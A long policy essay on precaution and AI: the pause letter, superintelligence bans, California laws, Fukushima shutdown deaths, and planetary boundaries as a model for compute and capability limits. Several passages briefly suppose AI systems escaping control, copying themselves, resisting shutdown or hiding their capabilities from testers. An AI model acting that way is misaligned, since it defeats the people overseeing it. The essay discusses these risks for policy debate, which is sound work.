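The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) brought the burden-of-proof demand on AI to a wide public. Its signatories wanted companies to develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. They asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

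That phrase comes from criminal law and sets a very high bar, but the letter's footnote supports it with the OECD's AI principles, which only require that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The signatories did not explain what should happen if six months passed without adequate protocols. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not describe how to verify it.

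More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time of that report, and the total later reached 31,810. Critics put the burden of proof on the signatories. Within days, Samuel (2023) complained in *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'* that they had cited "yet to be proven 'dangers'". Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, that year.

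Two months after the letter, its own organisers reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), the Future of Life Institute still called for a pause for extremely powerful systems, but also proposed rules modelled on the approval of new medicines. Before deploying a system above some capability threshold, its developer would have to show that it posed no "undue risk" and that its benefits outweighed its harms. This is a more reasonable standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it lets benefits count. But across the two documents, the institute asked for three different standards of proof in ten weeks.

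The Institute dropped the time limit from its next major appeal, released on 22 October 2025. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support for going ahead. The second condition partly addresses Häggström's concern about consent, since the public could refuse even if scientists were satisfied.

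*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters from across American politics, including the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Institute's count later passed 134,000.

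The supporters did not agree on what they had signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, the two descriptions have the same effect for now, but they would differ as soon as a company claimed to have met the conditions. That ambiguity probably helped to build the coalition, but it would be much less helpful to anyone drafting a law.

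No government adopted the prohibition, but within a year the demand had reached Congress. On 25 March, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The bill cites the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The Senate sent it to committee.

Then, on 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill aimed at the technology itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. The pause would last until a new federal regulator "is up and running" and has established "clear rules and model review processes". Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

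This is no longer quite a demand that developers prove safety, because the pause would end when the government had done its own work, regardless of any evidence of safety from companies. The regulator might later make companies prove their models safe, but that would depend on rules nobody has written.

The sponsors also define superintelligence more broadly than the Institute does. The Institute uses the term for AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Read literally, the definition may include models already on sale. A law that bans products people use every day is far harder to pass than one that bans a future danger, and the wording makes it easy for opponents to conflate the two.

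The sponsors' case for the bill has also moved away from classic precaution. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* emphasizes past events, above all the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. It also holds companies to their promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. These arguments don't require the audience to act on an unproven danger, so they avoid Samuel's 2023 complaint.

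Advocates of precaution on AI have not yet won over Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support Sanders' bill would attract, and the bill has not become law.

### Laws that ask for less

Two California bills come closest to a controlled comparison. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, which requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to show that a model is safe before they release it.

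The same legislator wrote both bills, in the same state and under the same governor, so the second bill's weaker demand probably explains much of the difference in outcome. But Newsom had also commissioned expert advice between the two bills, and Anthropic endorsed the second.

The EU's AI Act likewise makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but they need no approval before release. The EU later moved to weaken and delay even this law. In Washington, mild bills have stalled along with drastic ones. One bill in the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of federal AI proposals, the REAL Act, would only make federal officials disclose their use of AI-generated content in publications. As of February 2026, it had not advanced beyond introduction. In some places, asking for less clearly improves a bill's chances, but it doesn't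 guarantee that the bill will pass.

Whether such laws count as a success for precaution depends on how the principle is defined. The OECD treats it as a way to manage how an innovation enters use, not as grounds for banning it, with regulators learning from experiments and gradual expansion. SB 53 fits that description well but falls far short of the standard in the Wingspread statement.

Transparency laws are weak in an emergency because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI's agents had been active for days before anyone noticed. The laws may still be valuable for the information they produce over time. If developers' own reports showed that testing often fails, advocates would have much better evidence for demanding prior approval.

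### Did precaution stop nuclear power?

Seven months after the pause letter, the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he treats AI safety and environmentalism as parts of one hostile tradition. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reproduces the central passage. Andreessen complains of "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades" against technology, which he says has operated under names including existential risk, sustainability, the precautionary principle and the limits of growth. He argues that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that preventing an AI that would have saved them is a form of murder.

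His main historical example is nuclear power. In a sentence quoted by AI for Less Suffering, he says the precautionary principle was "invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ...", which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

That is historically wrong. The principle grew out of West German air pollution policy in the early 1970s, while the government was promoting nuclear power. It became important in international treaties from the 1980s, according to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, and gained its best-known wording at Rio in 1992. By then the American nuclear boom was long over. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. They stopped ordering because construction costs and interest rates had risen and electricity demand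 was growing more slowly than they had expected.

Andreessen could make a weaker claim, that a precautionary attitude did the damage before anyone named it. This claim has some support, since American regulators kept changing their safety requirements during the 1970s and 1980s, and builders had to redo work on half-finished plants at great expense. But safety rules cannot fully explain nuclear power's difficulties. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 had federal loan guarantees and political support, and still cost around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. Quiggin describes nuclear power in this century as a series of failed revivals.

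Quiggin contrasts this with solar power, which adds about 400 gigawatts a year, nearly the world's entire nuclear capacity. The comparison overstates solar's contribution, since a gigawatt of panels generates much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors. But the fall in panel prices shows that investors had commercial reasons to lose interest in reactors.

Europe's experience also suggests that nuclear power can survive precaution. EU treaties have included the precautionary principle since the 1990s, and the OECD reports that reactors supply about a quarter of the EU's electricity. France added the principle to its constitution in 2005 and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. Most of those plants were built before the amendment, though, so they are weak evidence of whether precaution discourages new ones. Germany, which closed its last reactors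 in 2023, supports Andreessen's argument much better.

### Deaths after Fukushima

Critics of precaution get their best numbers from Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and within 14 months every reactor in the country had shut down. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) estimate that the shutdown killed more people than the accident did. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published their research summary, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*.

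The economists argue that power companies replaced nuclear electricity with imported fossil fuels, which raised prices by around 10% in regions that had used little nuclear power and by nearly 40% in some that had relied on it. Households responded by using less electricity, especially in winter. The economists found that cold weather became more deadly where prices had risen most, and attributed at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices.

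That figure covers only Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population. The measured deaths from higher prices are slightly fewer than the 1,362 deaths the economists attribute to the accident (1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation). The headline claim depends on extending the result to the whole country, where the total would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere responded in the same way.

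The death count for the accident may also be too low. By March 2019, Fukushima Prefecture had recorded 2,268 deaths indirectly linked to the disaster, from causes such as the strain of living as evacuees. Some of those people had fled the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths. Even if it had, the extrapolated death toll attributed to electricity prices would still be larger.

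He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found a larger toll and a different mechanism. They attribute only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use to prices, and most of it to a government campaign that urged people to save power, for instance by setting air conditioners to 28°C or using fans. Regional targets were as high as a 15% cut in summer, and extreme temperatures became more deadly where the targets were higher. He and Tanaka link the campaign to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, with the greatest danger in summer, when Neidell and colleagues had found no effect.

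Both results support the conclusion that people died because electricity was short, but they disagree enough about how it happened that no single figure deserves much confidence. He and Tanaka's work also shifts some of the blame from the decision to close reactors to the way officials handled the shortage. A government that had protected elderly people's air conditioning and cut demand elsewhere might have saved many of them.

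Public panic only partly explains the shutdown, although a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), attributes it mostly to that. Reactors closed for mandatory inspections and operators then had to satisfy new safety standards, as *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* explains, and only five reactors were running in February 2018. Whatever prompted the closures, requiring operators to show that a plant meets a standard before it restarts is consistent with the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on them.

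A reader commenting on the same post makes a better objection. People take precautions against accidents that might happen, so the deaths from Japan's shutdown should be compared with the expected deaths from leaving the reactors on, not with the toll of an accident that had already occurred. The study doesn't estimate those expected deaths.

Some 4,600 deaths over four years is about 1,150 a year. If another accident would have killed as many people as Fukushima did, the shutdown would be justified on these numbers only if it prevented one roughly every 14 months, which is absurd. If an accident would have killed 100,000 people, an annual chance of a little over 1% would have been enough. The case against Japan's decision is therefore strong unless a far worse accident was reasonably likely. But a critic who applies the lesson to AI has to account for a worst case of eight billion deaths.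 The study does give AI safety advocates a reason to estimate the harm a pause would do, including any deaths, because their opponents will estimate it too.

When the research appeared in an academic journal in 2021, its title no longer mentioned the precautionary principle and its abstract no longer compared the deaths with those from the accident. The earlier version had already been used in energy politics. The US think tank American Experiment summarised it as a warning about shutting nuclear plants, under the headline *High Electricity Prices Killed More Than 1,280 People in Japan*.

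### Did the environmental pedigree give opponents their argument?

Opponents of AI regulation had an argument against precaution long before AI safety advocates asked for a pause. In the 2000s the philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in direct response to precaution, calling for policymakers to count the opportunities lost through restriction. In 2014 the policy analyst Adam Thierer published a book defending "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. Thierer presented this as the opposite of the precautionary principle and based his case mainly on the success of the internet.

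In 2020, more than two years before the pause letter, the Trump White House's budget office issued guidance telling federal agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard.

The advocates' own documents also draw little on environmentalism. The pause letter's precedents for stopping a technology are human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The Institute's May 2023 proposals rely on precedents from medicines, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. These advocates had not argued from ozone or climate change, so Andreessen was not answering such an argument.

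Given his beliefs and financial interests, he would have opposed a pause without the comparison too. In an earlier essay, from June 2023, he had attacked AI safety advocates by likening them to the campaigners behind America's prohibition of alcohol. Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism and infinite growth, and 404 Media pointed out that venture capitalists stand to gain from leaving decisions about AI to markets.

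The environmental record added a vivid story to the attack on AI safety advocates. "Regulation slows innovation" is abstract, but the claim that activists killed nuclear power and left the world burning coal gives listeners someone to blame and a loss they can picture. It also appeals to some people who care about climate change. The link probably made the attack more memorable, though it's hard to believe that advocates could have avoided it by using a different vocabulary.

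Since 2025, American officials who oppose AI regulation have mostly criticised it in terms other than precaution. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration promised to reject "radical climate dogma", but it was referring to the power plants and data centres that AI needs, and it objected to AI rules as red tape. When President Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, he cited competition with other countries and the burden of complying with 50 different sets of rules.

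The older language survives among think tanks and investors. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto's vision of technology. The firm evidently still stands by the manifesto, but officials have found that they can oppose precaution by citing rivalry with China, without arguing about nuclear power.

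## Can AI have limits like the planet's?

Governments can't share out a carbon budget until someone decides how much carbon dioxide is too much. Since 2009, Earth scientists have proposed limits of this kind, called planetary boundaries, for nine pressures on the planet. AI has no equally well-known set of limits, though lawmakers have set thresholds for computing power, companies have listed the capabilities they consider dangerous, and campaigners want an international treaty on red lines.

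### How scientists set a planetary boundary

A group of 29 scientists led by Johan Rockström introduced the idea in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*, published in *Nature* in 2009. For each process that helps keep the planet stable, such as the climate or the ozone layer, they choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that tracks human pressure on the process. They then estimate the range of values in which serious change could begin. Because nobody knows where in that range the danger starts, they treat it as a zone of uncertainty and put the boundary at the cautious end.

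The reference point for planetary boundaries is the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago. In *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*, Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024) put its average surface temperature at around 14°C, with swings of half a degree either way. Modern humans have existed for at least 250,000 years, but they took up farming and settled life only in this stable period. In *Earth System Stability*, Denton and Rockström call the Holocene the only state of the planet known to support human development. A boundary is meant to keep the Earth in roughly that state.

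The pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide was 280 parts per million (ppm), and the scientists set the boundary at 350. They originally put the far end of the zone, where high risk begins, at 550 ppm, but lowered it to 450 in 2015 because newer research suggested the dangers were worse. Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in the second half of the twentieth century. By 2025 it had reached 423, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*.

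The table gives six of the nine processes, with values from the 2023 assessment. For ozone, oceans and forests, a lower number is worse.

| Process | Control variable | Baseline | Boundary | High-risk line | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 280 | 350 | 450 | 417 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 290 | 275.5 | 261 | 284.6 |
| Ocean acidification | Carbonate saturation of surface water | 3.44 | 2.75 | 2.41 | 2.8 |
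| Land use | Original forest remaining (%) | 100 | 75 | 54 | 60 |
| Species loss | Extinctions per million species per year | 1 | 10 | 100 | Over 100 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety checks (%) | None existed | 0 | Not set | Not quantified |

### Seven boundaries crossed

The scientists counted three crossed boundaries in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. In 2025 they added ocean acidification as the seventh, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*. The 2026 edition of *Planetary Health Check*, a yearly report from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, still lists seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that all seven are getting worse and four are in the high-risk zone.

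Part of that rise comes from changes in measurement. In 2015 people were using about 2,600 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, under a boundary of 4,000. For 2023 the scientists switched to the share of land where river flow or soil moisture has left its normal range, and humanity was over the new limit. Land use also crossed its boundary after a change of measure, when remaining forest replaced cropland in 2015. Novel entities, mostly synthetic chemicals, had no numerical limit in the first two editions. The new measures had good reasons behind them, since a global total for water use can't show whether a particular river is running dry. But someone who hears "three, four, six, seven" will assume that the planet has crossed four more of the boundaries set in 2009, although three of those four limits were introduced later.

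The ozone layer is the one clear recovery. The world crossed that boundary in the late 1980s and came back inside it because of the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed 22 years before anyone proposed planetary boundaries. In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, Biermann and Kim (2020) conclude that the boundary added little there. The framework has reached officials. Rockström and colleagues report that three of the ten scientific papers that policy documents cite most are about planetary boundaries, but it is much harder to find an environmental pressure that fell because of the framework.

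### Cliff edge or slope?

Ecologists have made the most persistent scientific objection. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, argue that a global limit on extinctions has no clear meaning. The extinction rate spikes whenever the last member of a species dies, and they see no reason why that should make the planet collapse. They also think the framework encourages complacency, because governments that stay under a limit may feel no need to understand what is happening inside ecosystems.

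Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen answered the online version in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They wrote that they had never claimed that biodiversity has a global tipping point, and that they assume most of the nine processes have none. Even where a tipping point probably exists, they set the boundary short of it. They include species loss because living things help regulate the climate and the water cycle. On complacency, they point out that governments kept the ozone rules after the ozone layer was back within its boundary.

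The critics, Montoya and colleagues, wrote in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that they still struggled to distinguish between boundaries, tipping points and safe operating spaces.

Rockström's side is right about the original text, which distinguishes processes that show threshold behaviour from those that don't. But the framework's promoters keep blurring this distinction, so readers could understandably expect sudden change when a boundary is crossed. The Stockholm Resilience Centre says the boundaries together mark "a critical threshold for risks to societies", and PIK warns that breaching them risks irreversible damage to our life support system.

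That blurring invites tests that the framework will fail. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, looked for signs of collapse in 1,623 series of African wildlife counts. About two-thirds of the series contained four counts or fewer and fluctuated wildly. In series with at least seven counts, average numbers were rising or close to stable. Of the 14 mammal species with the best data, only the black rhino was mostly in decline, because of poaching. Trends among large mammals in well-managed reserves are weak evidence about insects or plants, and a boundary with no tipping point doesn't imply a sudden crash anyway. Still, Pimm and colleagues fear that talk of catastrophe gives professional doubters an easy counterexample and distracts from conservation that works.

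AI safety advocates face the same choice between describing a cliff and describing a slope whenever they propose a numerical limit. A limit on a system that could escape human control suggests a cliff. A slope better describes accumulative risk, in which ordinary systems gradually weaken institutions. If advocates warn of a cliff in that case, they will look wrong each time developers pass the limit and nothing happens.

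### Who chooses the safety margin?

Even a perfect measurement of the danger zone would not settle how far from it to stay. The 2009 article said that a safe distance depends on "normative judgements" about how societies deal with risk. Yet Rockström and colleagues still say they set boundaries on purely biophysical grounds, without regard to human needs or feasibility.

Some of the planetary boundaries are hard to accept as limits set by nature. The ozone boundary is exactly 5% below the baseline and the ocean boundary exactly 20% below. Scientists chose these round percentages, though they can give reasons for them. The Earth Commission, a scientific body that Rockström co-chairs, has since set different warming limits for different goals: 1.5°C to keep the planet stable and 1°C to avoid significant harm to people.

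*Beyond Planetary Boundaries* (Shellenberger, Nordhaus and Blomqvist, 2012) argues that every number set as a planetary limit reflects the outcomes preferred by the people who set it, so analysts should publish several numbers and explain the trade-offs. In Scientific American's *Walking the Line*, Blomqvist gives the example of nitrogen fertiliser, which pollutes rivers and coasts but is used to grow food for more than half of humanity. In Carbon Brief's *‘Safe and just’ climate boundary has already been breached, says contested study*, the ecologist Ruth DeFries similarly objects that fixed global limits ignore people's ability to adapt.

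Biermann and Kim are more worried about power. A parliament that sets a pollution target weighs the river against jobs and food. If experts present the same figure as a natural boundary, politicians can only obey it. Almost everyone behind the 2009 proposal was a natural scientist, and they did not systematically consult governments or civil society. Yet their choices could harm particular countries. A rule to keep 75% of the world's original forest puts pressure on countries that still have forests, while Europeans cleared most of theirs centuries ago.

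"Planetary boundaries: Guiding human development on a changing planet", the 2015 update to the framework, defends boundaries as a way to inform political decisions without dictating them. That defence works only if people can tell the science from the judgement about risk, and a single number hides the difference.

### Choosing the risk first

In 2014 Seth Baum, who studied global catastrophes, and Itsuki Handoh, who studied long-term sustainability, proposed a way to set environmental limits according to acceptable risk. In the essay *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2014) points out that staying below 350 ppm gives only some probability that the ice sheets will survive. Policymakers should therefore first choose how large a chance of crossing the threshold they will accept, and scientists should then calculate the limit that matches it.

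Let F(x) be the probability that the dangerous threshold lies at or below x. If society accepts a probability p of crossing it, the limit is the value of x at which F(x) = p. Scientists are responsible for F and the public for p.

Suppose the carbon threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 550 ppm, and a government will accept a 5% chance of crossing it. Because 5% of that 200 ppm range is 10 ppm, the limit would be 360 ppm. A government that accepted no risk would have to stop at 350 ppm, where the scientists put the boundary.

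The same calculation gives the chance that we have already crossed the threshold. At 423 ppm, on these assumptions, that chance is 73/200, or 36.5%. If the range ends at 450 ppm instead, the chance rises to 73%, though the limit falls only from 360 to 355 ppm. Neither percentage is a real estimate, but the example shows that people can disagree a lot about how bad things are while roughly agreeing on where the limit should have been.

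The second part of the proposal matters more for AI. In *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, Baum and Handoh (2014) observe that planetary boundaries mark thresholds in nature and leave open what would happen to people. Writers sometimes treat them as limits on existential risk anyway, and *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* calls them an accepted way of thinking about it. Baum and Handoh give the example of phosphorus. Fertiliser washing into the sea could eventually strip the oceans of oxygen and kill most marine life, though probably not for thousands of years. Even then, civilisation might survive without seafood. They therefore want a separate boundary for human systems, beyond which humanity risks catastrophe, and a limit on AI would have to be of this kind.

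### The same sum for computing power

The obvious control variable for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is easy to estimate in advance, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

Suppose there is a threshold somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 operations beyond which a model could escape human control. These figures are invented too. Because the range is so wide, it makes sense to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each of the four tenfold steps is equally likely to contain the threshold. Accepting a 5% chance of crossing it means going 5% of the way through the four steps, or 0.2 of a step, so the limit is 10^26.2, about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

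This calculation is far more fragile than the carbon one, though it looks as rigorous. If we spread the probability evenly over the number of operations, as we did with ppm, nearly all of it falls in the top tenfold step. The limit rises to about 5 × 10^28, more than 300 times as high, with the same range and the same tolerance for risk. If we make the opposite switch for carbon and spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of ppm, the limit only moves from 360 to 358 ppm. The AI limit therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the probability curve, and nobody has evidence about that shape.

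A 5% chance of crossing the threshold is also far too high if crossing it leads to extinction. By Huw Price's aviation standard of one in 10 million, the limit is practically 10^26, the bottom of the range we made up. The stricter the safety standard, the more the limit depends on where we assume the danger could begin.

The limit would also have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. If the gain were exactly threefold, the whole danger range would move down by a factor of three each year. The limit would fall from 1.6 × 10^26 operations to about 5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.8 × 10^25 after two, and it would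 drop below 10^25 after about two and a half years.

Carbon dioxide doesn't change in a comparable way. Scientists lowered the high-risk line from 550 to 450 ppm because they had learned more, while the gas trapped heat as before. The safe level of carbon dioxide can shift a little, since a planet with less forest tolerates less warming, but not by a factor of three every year. Training compute also doesn't count capability gained after training, when a company can fine-tune a model, give it tools or let it work longer on each problem.

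Developers who pass a compute limit without disaster will also want to raise it. If a model trained with 10^27 operations proves harmless, we can rule out a danger threshold below that number, and the same 5% rule then allows 1.4 × 10^27, almost nine times the original limit. This reasoning is sound if a dangerous model would be noticed promptly, but a year without disaster is much weaker evidence if the model could hide what it can do. Ice sheets raise the same difficulty, because one that has passed its tipping point may take centuries to melt.

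### The limits AI developers already face

Lawmakers have used training compute more modestly. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and puts its heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. These thresholds trigger duties but don't cap the size of a model, so they are less like planetary boundaries than like the weight above which a lorry needs a special licence.

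Legislators knew that compute thresholds would become outdated. The European Commission can change its threshold to reflect better algorithms, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A company above the threshold can argue that its model isn't dangerous. There are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Efficiency gains favor lowering it, because a given capability needs less compute each year. But Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so regulators who want to concentrate on the few most advanced developers have reason to raise it. A threshold that identifies the leading companies will diverge from one that marks a danger, even if the two start out the same.

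Companies have tried to measure the danger more directly with capability thresholds. Instead of counting operations, they test whether a model could, for example, help a person with basic training make a biological weapon. Anthropic's first policy of this kind, from September 2023, closely resembles a planetary boundary, with a control variable and a safety margin. The variable was "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. The policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase and aimed to set its warning threshold early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase before the real danger, so the margin was wider than the gap between tests.

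Companies have acted on such margins. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, but adding safeguards cost them far less than halting the releases would have.

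Biermann and Kim's complaint about experts choosing the limits applies more strongly to AI, since the experts work for the companies that the limits restrain. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company in a race, but it means the most reckless developer can loosen everybody's limits, which couldn't happen with a physical boundary.

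The Global Call for AI Red Lines was an attempt to take the choice away from companies. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched it during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers, among them the French Center for AI Safety, suggested examples but left the list to governments. The examples included uses of AI, such as putting it in command of nuclear weapons, and behaviours or capabilities, such as a system copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown. Governments now have less than four weeks left and look very unlikely to meet the deadline.

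A ban on a use needs no control variable, because an inspector can establish that a model must not launch missiles without knowing how capable it is. A red line on a capability is harder to enforce, because crossing it is already dangerous. Biermann and Kim describe planetary boundaries as fences that keep people back from a cliff, but a rule against AI that copies itself leaves no such margin. By the time anyone confirms a violation, the copies may be out of reach. To enforce such a rule, governments would also need an earlier warning level, set where a model shows some of the necessary skills but can't yet combine them. Advocates of red lines could borrow at least this idea directly from the Earth scientists.

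### What carries over

The biggest problem with modeling AI limits on the planet's is that AI has no known safe state to return to. Earth scientists can describe one, the Holocene, because people have lived in it for more than 11,000 years. When the pause letter made GPT-4 the ceiling, that model had been on sale for eight days. Models of that level have now been in use for more than three years, and someone could propose them as a baseline. But three years is too short to reveal their slower social effects, and experience with them is no guide to far more capable systems.

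Nobody has observed the threshold either. Climate scientists can use ice cores to study how the planet behaved at other levels of carbon dioxide, and they can model ice sheets from known physics. There is no comparable record of superintelligence. The carbon range in the example simplified real research, but the compute range was a guess.

The planetary boundary for synthetic chemicals, which has no Holocene baseline, is the best model for AI. Plastics and synthetic pesticides did not exist before industry, so scientists could not base a limit on the amount present when the planet was stable. Instead, they set the limit at zero releases of synthetic chemicals without rigorous safety tests. The equivalent for AI would be that no developer releases a sufficiently advanced model untested. This approach does not require finding a safe quantity, so it avoids the drifting variable and the invented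 range. But it depends entirely on the quality of the tests, and Häggström thinks the case for controlled development fails on that point. The chemical precedent is also not encouraging about compliance, since scientists consider the boundary crossed and the 2023 assessment could not quantify by how much.

Safety margins carry over better if they are set for capabilities rather than raw compute. Publishing a separate figure for the risk people will accept also carries over better. If a company or regulator had to state its p, voters could compare it with their own, and Altman's critics would have something more definite to dispute than a general assurance of safety. DeFries's point about adaptation also applies, since better defences can make the same capability less dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less harm once defenders have used it to repair them.

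Regular public monitoring is the easiest part to copy. A yearly report with a single page of indicators lets journalists quickly see what is getting worse. An AI version could track the largest training runs, results on dangerous-capability tests and serious incidents, though it would need to appear more than once a year. It would also need developers' help, because anyone with the right instrument can measure atmospheric carbon dioxide, but only the company knows what its unreleased models can do. Disclosure laws like SB 53 are therefore a first step towards monitoring. The planetary record is a reason not to expect too much from monitoring, since most of the indicators have worsened over the 17 years that scientists have published them.

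### Earth alignment is a separate idea

Researchers have also brought planetary boundaries into AI policy in a quite different sense. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) propose that governments and companies steer AI so that it helps keep the planet stable. Earth alignment is about what AI does to the environment and to the societies that have to look after it, whereas "alignment" in AI safety usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

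The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* lists criteria for AI. It should speed up the move to sustainable production, or at least not obstruct it. People in poorer regions should have fair access to AI tools, and power should not collect in a few hands. AI should also support social trust and reliable information. The researchers worry about emissions from data centres, and also that efficiency can increase consumption, as when cheaper deliveries lead people to order more. They want governments to label AI systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as "high" or "unacceptable" risk.

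A superintelligent system that ran on solar power could meet the environmental criterion until it escaped control, and a perfectly obedient one could be used to find more oil. The two programmes overlap on transparency and concentrated power, but the Earth alignment researchers want investors to favour open-source projects, while many AI safety advocates want to keep the most capable models closed.

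## Do appeals to future generations strengthen the case for AI safety?

Planetary boundaries describe conditions that scientists think are worth keeping. Environmentalists add the moral argument that people born later will need these conditions too. The idea gained official standing in 1987, when a UN commission chaired by Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". AI safety advocates can make a similar appeal, but it is harder to make when the harm they fear is extinction, because extinction would leave no later generations to suffer an injustice.

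### Why later people might have claims on us

The environmental argument has three premises:

1. People who live later have moral claims on people alive now.
2. What people do now can gravely harm them.
3. They cannot consent to that harm or vote against it.

Campaigners conclude that people alive now should restrain themselves and that governments need some way to represent those who come later. The people of 2150 can't protest or sue the way a village downstream of a polluting factory can.

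The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the argument a general form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas thought older ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and the near future because people had little power to do lasting damage. Modern technology gave them that power, so he proposed a new rule requiring the effects of our actions to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also advised giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones when so much is at stake, an early form of precautionary reasoning.

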